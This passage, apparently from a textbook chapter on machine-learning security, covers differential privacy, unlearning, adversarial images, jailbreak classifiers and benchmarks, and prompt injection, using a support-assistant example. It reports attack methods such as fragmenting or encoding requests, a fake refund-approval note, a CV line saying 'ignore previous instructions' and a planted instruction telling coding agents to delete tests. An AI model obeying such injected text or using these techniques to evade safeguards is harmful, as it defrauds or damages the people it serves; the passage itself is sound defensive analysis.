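In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy (ε at most 2). Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Private fine-tuning usually reduces quality less because the model has already learned the language, but it does not protect the pre-training data.

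The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's records are sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences is not well protected. When information is spread across k records, its ε is kε. If ε = 2 per ticket, the bound for a customer with five tickets is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. The company with the support assistant should therefore treat all of one customer's tickets as a single record.

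The same formula bounds the effect of data poisoning. The company wanted a guarantee that no 300 tickets from customers could make its assistant approve an improper refund. If ε applies to each ticket, changing 300 of them can multiply the probability of a bad model by up to e^(300ε), again ignoring δ. With ε = 2, that factor is e⁶⁰⁰, which is too large to guarantee anything. To keep it near 20, the company would need ε = 0.01, which requires so much noise that the assistant would probably learn very little from the tickets.

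### Unlearning

An administrator can delete a customer's rows from a database on request. Machine unlearning aims to do the same for a trained model, so that nobody can distinguish it from a model that was never trained on the data. One exact method divides the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This is impractical for large language models, since each model would be trained on only a fraction of the text.

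Rando and colleagues note that the aim has also changed from removing individual records to removing whole topics. Knowledge about biological weapons is spread across many documents and overlaps with ordinary virology, which the developer wants to keep, so it is hard to define a successful result.

Most unlearning methods for language models continue training until the model stops producing the unwanted material. Often this only suppresses the knowledge, which stays in the weights, and a little more training brings it back. In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the dangerous knowledge that one prominent method was supposed to have removed. A model's failure to output a fact is poor evidence that the fact is gone. Suppression is more useful against someone who can only send queries, although the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT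 shows that queries alone can sometimes extract suppressed material.

### Customer data in the support tickets

The company has little reason to fear that a competitor will distil its assistant, because distillation would take tens of thousands of extra emails, which would be noticeable in a mailbox that receives 1,000 a day, and the competitor could get better answers from a frontier model. The personal data in the old tickets is a more serious problem. An attacker might write "My name is Maria Jansen and my delivery address is" and ask the assistant to complete the form. Email threads increase the risk because each reply quotes the earlier messages, so one address can appear in the training data many times.

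The company can measure this risk before it releases the assistant. It can add invented customers to the tickets, some once and others 20 times, and check after fine-tuning whether the model assigns their addresses a higher probability than similar addresses that were not in the tickets. It can also fine-tune a second model without the tickets from a group of real customers and compare the two models. Developers of large models can rarely afford this second test.

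The best protection is to keep personal data out of the weights. The company can delete quoted text and replace names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders, since the assistant can get current details from the order system, where ordinary access rules apply. Automatic redaction will miss some details, such as a customer explaining that she is returning an item because of her illness. Differentially private fine-tuning would limit the damage from these missed details, if the assistant still works well enough afterwards.

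The company can handle deletion requests without an approximate unlearning method. It can keep the original base model, remove the customer's tickets from the archive and repeat the fine-tuning, perhaps once a month. The new assistant will have learned nothing from those tickets. If the customer's address was also on a web page used to train the base model, the company can't remove it and can only try to filter it out of the replies.

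## Making a model resist adversarial inputs and jailbreaks

A program that writes past the end of a memory buffer is wrong whatever its purpose and whoever runs it, so tools can search for such errors automatically and proofs can rule them out. But no formal rule specifies which arrangements of pixels show a cat, or which answers would help a poisoner. Developers train models on examples because they can't write such rules down, so they can check the result only against more examples and human judgement.

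This matters for jailbreaks, where someone has to decide which answers are harmful, and for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get them wrong. Researchers have studied adversarial images for more than a decade and have found a workable substitute for the missing rule in the case of images.

### Small changes to images

The substitute starts from an image x with a known label y and assumes that a tiny change can't alter what the picture shows. Any tiny change that makes the model's answer wrong then counts as a violation. The attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

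max L(f(x + δ), y), where no pixel value changes by more than ε.

Here f is the model and L is its loss. Researchers often set ε to 8/255, which is eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

A linear model shows why such small changes can matter. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The attacker raises a value by 8/255 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 8/255 if its weight is negative, so every change pushes the score the same way. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01, the score rises by

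(8/255) × 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 47.

Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.12 if the weights are similar in magnitude, because most of the changes cancel out. A model can therefore handle grainy photos well and still fail against an attacker. Modern image models aren't linear, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate which way to nudge each pixel, take a small step and repeat.

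Adversarial training turns this attack into a defence. The developer looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y).

At each training step, the developer alters images to fool the current model, then trains it on those images with their correct labels. If each attack takes ten steps, training requires roughly eleven times as much computation.

Many defences that need less compute than adversarial training seemed to work until researchers tried well-designed attacks on them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven made it hard to calculate a useful gradient but left the adversarial examples in place. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training held up.

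The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported a model with a record 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The model scored 93.68% on unaltered images, so an attacker could fool it on about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right. Reaching that level took 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic.

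Larger models and more data help, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. The rule that a change smaller than ε leaves the correct label the same fails for those images, because the change has altered what the picture shows.

The rule also ignores larger changes that leave a picture easy to recognise. The same paper cites an attack that shifted colours while preserving brightness and cut the accuracy of some CIFAR-10 models to below 10%. Real attackers may not need to alter a picture at all. If the support company adds a model that checks customers' photos of damaged goods, a fraudster could send a photo of somebody else's broken vase instead of altering a photo of an intact one by 8/255.

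### Certified robustness

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against a better attack. Randomised smoothing does. The defender adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of that answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image with a length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

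can alter the smoothed answer. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The defender estimates the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including those nobody has invented yet. But changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 12.2, 19 times the radius. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, the guarantee covers less than half a brightness step per value. More noise would enlarge the radius if pA and pB stayed the same, but it also obscures the image, so pA usually falls.

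The certificate also shows only that the answer won't change, not that it is correct. It is still the closest equivalent in machine learning to the proof about the memory buffer.

### Why language models are harder

Rando and colleagues argue that researchers lost even this substitute when they moved from image classifiers to language models. A limit like ε makes sense for images because turning a photo of a cat into a photo of a dog is not an interesting attack. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original prompt to stay close to and can write anything, at any length, over any number of turns.

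The attacker's goal is also harder to define. Early studies judged success by searching the reply for set phrases, but a model can agree to help and then write something useless. Some prompts that produce harmful text aren't attacks. For example, someone who pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

Finding the worst attack is also harder for text than for images. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the loss rises, but cannot change a token slightly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. Automated attacks therefore tended to produce gibberish, while people had more success with role play, persuasion and long conversations. Defenders have the same problem, because adversarial training needs an automatic way to find strong attacks at every step. Without one, developers train mostly on attacks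 they already know.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image model has to recognise guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it, whereas a language model can refuse every request to explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but think developers have barely improved resistance in the worst case.

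### Classifiers around the model

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the most capable models now also have separate classifiers that can stop a conversation. Anthropic's are the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden content, and uses it to generate examples for training the classifiers.

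*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available classifier, explains why the constitution needs both halves. A category such as "cyber abuse" includes defensive analysis and journalism as well as attacks, so the classifier can't determine what to block from a list of forbidden topics alone. Even with both halves, a constitution is written in ordinary language, so whoever applies it has to interpret it.

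Anthropic tested a prototype by giving outsiders ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win, they had to find a universal jailbreak, here a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded.

Later testing found gaps, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes. Some attackers scattered pieces of a request through harmless text. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. Such tricks make the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a trick that lowers accuracy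 even less.

Their main remedy is an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. To save compute, they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to this classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the model's activations. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then uses a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to stop an exchange.

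Training the probe raised a problem of its own. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens to get z_t and multiply the error at each token by

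w_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens in the exchange).

Tokens with a low score add little to the penalty, so the probe can rate the shared paragraph as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot to the penalty.

The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got useful detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
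| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less, and it refuses only 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported. The gain in security is less certain. With only one success in 198,000 queries, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per 1,000, which is worse than the measured rate for the oldest system in the table. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The bounty hunters had not found one for the preceding version either, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated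 tools.

### Whether attacks are getting harder

In at least one important case, people no longer find better attacks than machines do. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, presents a fully automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5. The only feedback the attack needs from each query is whether the classifier flagged it. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack of this kind that had worked on its classifiers.

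If an attacker learns from being flagged, the provider can see the account repeatedly triggering the classifier. Account histories can therefore help defenders even when they misjudge individual prompts. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a stricter standard to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. However, determined attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, as the distillation campaigns did.

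Independent tests show large differences between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into components and used a program to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the same tools would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.

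FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to find, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

In May, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another, so good safeguards on two models protect the public much less if a third model of similar ability has weak ones.

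The newest models still fail sometimes. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, a single attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%. In the company's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 of those people succeeded at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.3% per attempt on the most resistant model to 11.4% on the least. A successful attempt here can be a single harmful answer, which is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

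Developers also report progress. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more of everything. FAR.AI couldn't find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model itself often complied in OpenAI's tests, which suggests that the classifiers around it blocked many attacks. The two sets of tests differ, though, so this is only a guess.

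Soon after Fable 5 launched, 0DIN had 11 jailbreaks that worked on it and expected the number to rise once more people could test the model. 0DIN runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The 11 jailbreaks may not be universal, so the count is compatible with FAR.AI's result.

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. The evidence contradicts the most pessimistic reading of Rando and colleagues, because the easiest known attack on the best-defended models now takes much more effort, which is progress in the worst case as well as the average one. Their point about definitions has held up much better.

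### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a leading model was offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement over what counts as a serious jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

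Anthropic argued that the finding was minor, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In its view, the technique had only got requests through in the "safety margin", meaning requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, although the US government's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

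Anthropic then published a more detailed specification that sorts requests into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses such as writing exploits, low-risk uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, do high-risk work every day. Whether this work is legitimate depends on who does it and with whose permission, and a classifier can't determine that from a prompt.

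Conventional access control can help here. Anthropic blocks high-risk work in Fable and offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to selected organisations. Version 5.2 keeps this arrangement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Another part of the specification depends on what other models can do. Fable should not find vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but it may find those that they would catch. The same answer can therefore become acceptable when a competitor releases a better model, whereas a buffer overflow in conventional software is still a bug even if other programs have it too. Anthropic illustrates this change in acceptability with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but today it would score zero because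 every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

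A shared scale would help developers and governments discuss a finding, but they could still disagree about the scores, or even about whether a jailbreak has happened. Kovacs, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic rejected one researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5 because some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and the rest contained only public information.

The safety margin also blocks some harmless requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to a weaker model. That means fewer than one session in 20 did, compared with one request in 2,000 refused by the weapons classifiers. The first rate counts sessions and the second counts requests, and some of the blocked requests were presumably harmful. Still, we would expect a higher rate for Fable, because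 ordinary programmers often ask about security flaws, while few people have harmless reasons to ask about nerve agents.

### Limits on filtering

Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that there are language models that no efficient prompt filter can protect. The proof relies on the filter having to run faster and use less computation than the model. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computation to solve but the filter doesn't. The filter can't distinguish this puzzle from one that hides a harmless request. They also identify a natural setting in which filtering the output is computationally intractable, and conclude that filters with no access to the model's internals can't be enough.

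Training can make a harmful answer extremely unlikely but not impossible, because models give every token a probability above zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) tested whether filters could remove the remaining chance of harmful output. On real models, some chance remained even with stronger filters that could make more queries.

That result is consistent with the theorem, but ordinary filter mistakes could also explain it. The practical attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers are closer to the proof, because they relied on the model reassembling a request that the filter couldn't recognise. Defenders still have several ways around the theorem. They can refuse anything that looks like a puzzle, because few honest customers send one. They can check the reply as well as the prompt, which helps unless the attacker disguises both. They can also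 use probes, which the theorem doesn't cover because they read the protected model's activations and the theorem is about purely external filters.

For now, attackers who disguise a request usually get worse answers, and this helps developers more than the theoretical limit on defenses hurts them. A more capable model might lose less accuracy on disguised requests, which would make the theoretical limit matter more.

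### The support assistant's rules

The support company has to write its own specification, because classifiers for weapons and cyberattacks don't protect it from a customer who wants a refund that the rules forbid. Anthropic lists fraud as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, and no outside developer knows the company's refund policy.

The assistant's narrow task makes this easier, because the company can list what it may discuss, such as orders, deliveries and returns, and send everything else to an employee. A filter that wrongly blocked 2% of 1,000 daily messages would create 20 extra emails a day for the staff, which is annoying but manageable. The same error rate would be unacceptable for a general chatbot with millions of users.

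Before training a filter, the company can test whether its rules are clear enough by having two employees separately judge the same 200 refund requests. If they disagree on 20, the rules leave one case in ten unsettled, and no filter trained on their judgements can be shown to do better. Even clear rules and a perfect filter won't stop a customer who lies about a broken vase, who doesn't need a jailbreak because an honest customer could have sent exactly the same message.

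### What a solution would require

For images, researchers could call the problem solved if a model's certified accuracy came close to its ordinary accuracy for every change that people consider insignificant. Rando and colleagues suggest defining similarly limited problems for language models, such as jailbreaks in which the attacker controls only a prefix of fixed length. Solving such a problem wouldn't stop real attackers, who can write what they like, but working on it would let researchers measure progress and perhaps prove results.

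Anthropic thinks complete robustness to jailbreaks in general is probably impossible. A more modest goal is to increase the effort an attacker needs, which Saltzer and Schroeder called the work factor. That requires a definition of harm clear enough for independent experts to agree on how to classify nearly every answer, including borderline ones.

It also requires a minimum cost for any successful attack, at a rate of false refusals that customers will accept. Tests like FAR.AI's can't establish that minimum. Finding a jailbreak for $58 proves that an attacker needs at most $58, but failing to find one for $14,000 doesn't rule out a cheaper method. Cryptographers can often derive a minimum cost from an assumption about a hard mathematical problem, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for a language model's refusals.

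## Handling untrusted text: prompt injection

The attacker in a jailbreak types to the model, but a prompt injection can come from someone who never uses the system and only writes something that it will read. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may do so. This injection is indirect because the instruction arrives in a document, whereas in a direct injection a user types the instruction to override the developer's rules.

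The distinction is less clear for the support assistant because the customer who writes in is both the person it serves and a stranger whose text the company has no reason to trust.

### A web form and a mailbox

Suppose a web shop lets customers look up their orders by email address. A careless programmer builds the database query by pasting the customer's input between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '...'`

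An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`. The quotation mark after the x closes the one the programmer opened, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. The query now selects every order where the address is x or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everybody's orders.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`, and the database parses it, which fixes the structure of the command. The program then supplies the customer's input separately, as the value for `?`. The database looks for orders whose email address is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks, because no input can change the command's structure.

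Suppose a fraudster emails the support assistant to complain about a broken lamp. He includes a note to the assistant claiming that the returns team has already approved a full refund and telling it to issue the refund without asking for photos. The model receives the note in the same sequence of tokens as the company's instructions. If the note makes a refund request likely enough, the model writes one and the refund tool issues the payment.

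| Step | Web form with a parameterised query | Support assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer writes | A query with a blank | Instructions in English |
| The attacker writes | A database command | A note about an approved refund |
| The program passes on | Query and input separately | Instructions and email in one sequence |
| The action depends on | The query's structure, which the input can't change | Everything in the sequence |
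| Result | No matching order | Possibly a refund |

The company can't copy the database's solution by having the model process its instructions first. The template alone determines the structure of a database command, but the assistant's action must also depend on the email, because the email is how the company learns that a lamp is broken. The company wants the assistant to treat the email as evidence but not as a command, and nobody knows how to define that difference precisely enough for software to enforce it inside a model.

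### The confused deputy

David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that developers should stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection. He described a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user, who had no permission to write to the billing file in the same directory, gave its name as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

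Engineers can fix this by making the user pass a permission along with the file name. The compiler then uses the user's permission to write debugging output and its own to write statistics. A user can't pass a permission they don't have. This works because each write has a clear origin.

A language model's refund request has no single origin, since the model produced it from both the company's instructions and the customer's email. Even if someone could trace the request to the email, the classical fix of checking the sender's permissions would block honest customers too, since no customer has permission to issue refunds.

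David C concludes that developers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is intolerable. He worries that companies are building language models into most applications before dealing with injection, as they once did with databases. He explains why a complete fix is unlikely with current models, but not how often attacks will succeed, which has to be measured in experiments.

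### Instructions that an agent should follow

An assistant cannot avoid prompt injection by ignoring all instructions found in data, because some legitimate tasks require following them. When a customer emails "please cancel my order and send the replacement to my office," carrying out those instructions is the assistant's job. A coding agent installing a program needs to follow the installation guide. A user who tells an assistant to "do what Anna asks in her last message" is explicitly telling it to take instructions from data.

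A better rule would let the agent follow an instruction in a document only when doing so serves the user's request. But the agent then has to judge what the user wants and who has the authority to ask for what, and an attacker can write text that misleads it. The fraudster's note, for example, is phrased to look like a normal step in handling a return.

The fraudster doesn't need to write an instruction. He could just claim, falsely, that the returns team has confirmed the damage. If the company has told the assistant to refund confirmed damage, the assistant will follow that instruction and pay. A rule about instructions doesn't cover this case, so the company would have to check the claim against its own returns records.

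### Marking untrusted text

Developers can mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from their instructions. The simplest method puts a tag before and after each email. Microsoft uses a family of such techniques called "spotlighting", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Some versions insert a special character between all the words of the untrusted text, or encode the whole text, so that no part of it looks like an ordinary instruction.

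An attacker who can guess the closing tag can include it in an email and follow it with text that appears to come from the developer. The program can prevent this by choosing a new random tag for every message. But even an unforgeable tag only changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens, so the model may still follow the attacker's instructions. David C accepts that marking untrusted text makes attacks harder and objects only to treating it as a security boundary.

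### Training an order of priority

Developers also train models to rank instructions, usually with the developer's above the user's and both above anything in a document or web page. The training resembles adversarial training for images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that produces injections. OpenAI trains the model to resist them while still completing the legitimate task, since the model could otherwise learn to resist injections by ignoring every document.

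In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-ranking instructions.

OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, on 22 September. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes that figure from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's results. If the figure is right, Sol fails nearly 14 times as often as Astra. A company that answers 1,000 support emails a day may well choose the cheaper model.

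Ranking is most useful when two instructions conflict. If the company forbids refunds above $100 and someone emails to demand $500, a model that has learned the ranking will refuse. The fraudster's note is harder to handle because it is consistent with the company's instruction to refund approved returns. The model also has to work out the rank of each piece of text, and its only evidence is the sequence of tokens that the attacker helped write.

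### Detecting injections

A detector inspects incoming text before the model acts on it. The crudest detectors search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on these detectors because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He is also wary of any product whose maker promises to stop prompt injection altogether.

Trained detectors do better, but their quality varies. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that combined many known techniques. Against Claude Opus 4.5 without added safeguards, 8.0% of attempts succeeded. The company's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

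Whether a sentence is an injection also depends on the task. "Forward this invoice to accounts" is a normal request in one mailbox and an attempted fraud in another. A detector that reads only the email can't distinguish the two, and one that is also given the user's task has to make the same judgement as the model.

Anthropic's strongest protection, called auto mode, has two checks. Detectors called probes inspect what the agent's tools return, and a classifier then blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat the two independently. This is plausible for an email that makes an agent send passwords to a stranger, since the action looks suspicious whatever the email says. It is less plausible for an email seeking an undeserved refund, because a well-written complaint could make both the email and the refund look ordinary.

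### Published results for browsers and other tools

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. Attackers had ten attempts per scenario. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. The attacks were also somewhat old. In the later system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that testers developed its browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. In that card's 110 scenarios, again no attack got past auto mode on Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, but one succeeded against Fable 5.

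Gray Swan's benchmark allows a comparison between companies. It uses public-contest attacks that worked on several models, and covers coding, using other tools and controlling a computer through its screen. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. The second column adds attacks from the spring.

| Model | Attacks from early 2026 | With spring attacks added |
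| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |

The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled within months. The new attacks and scenarios probably explain most of the increase, although Anthropic also changed the setup by letting its safety classifiers pass some requests to an older model. Comparisons between companies are rough too, because their models ran with different safeguards and the spring versions of the benchmark differed slightly. Still, Astra's 8.5% is much less reassuring than the 0.21% from OpenAI's own test. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, fifteen independent attempts would have only a 3.1% chance of succeeding at least once, so Gray Swan's attacks were evidently harder to resist.

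These figures date from September 2026 or earlier, and both companies have since released newer versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### A stronger attacker

The coding results depend even more on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. For the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering.

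| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5 against the earlier attacker but slightly less safe against the stronger one. Even with probes, the stronger Shade succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 against Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because real attackers risk detection with every attempt and can't practise on the exact system they want to attack. That objection is fair for a private coding agent but weaker for a support mailbox, where a fraudster can write from 15 addresses and read 15 replies.

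The results for Fable 5.1 also expose an unexpected weakness in its fallback to an older model. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as possible hacking, they pass it to Opus 4.8. All the stronger Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8's answers, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Some of this difference may arise because the classifiers send the two models different kinds of request. But an attacker might deliberately include text that triggers the switch, much as in a conventional downgrade attack, where the attacker forces two computers to fall back on an older, weaker form of encryption.

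Attack success also depends on the type of task, and results for one type can go out of date. In February, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer through its screen. The pattern is reversed for Fable 5.1. Shade succeeded in only 0.07% of attempts on screen control, while a stronger version of Shade for coding succeeded in more than half.

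### Attacks outside the laboratory

These percentages describe what happens when someone attacks, but there is much less public evidence about how often attacks occur. OWASP's incident counts can't be used to calculate that rate because they leave out failed attempts.

In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added an instruction telling AI coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. The AI Now Institute reports that Claude Code detected and stopped this, but other agents did not. The institute disputes that Claude Code's auto mode protects against better-disguised instructions.

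Other well-known examples are vulnerabilities that researchers found before any known theft. In 2025, they showed that an email with hidden text could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Cross also describes simulations in which OpenAI's testers found that some injections made an agent copy them into its own email replies, files and chat messages. The support assistant could spread an injection this way, because it sends replies all day and some of its customers may have assistants that read them.

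### A low rate and a boundary

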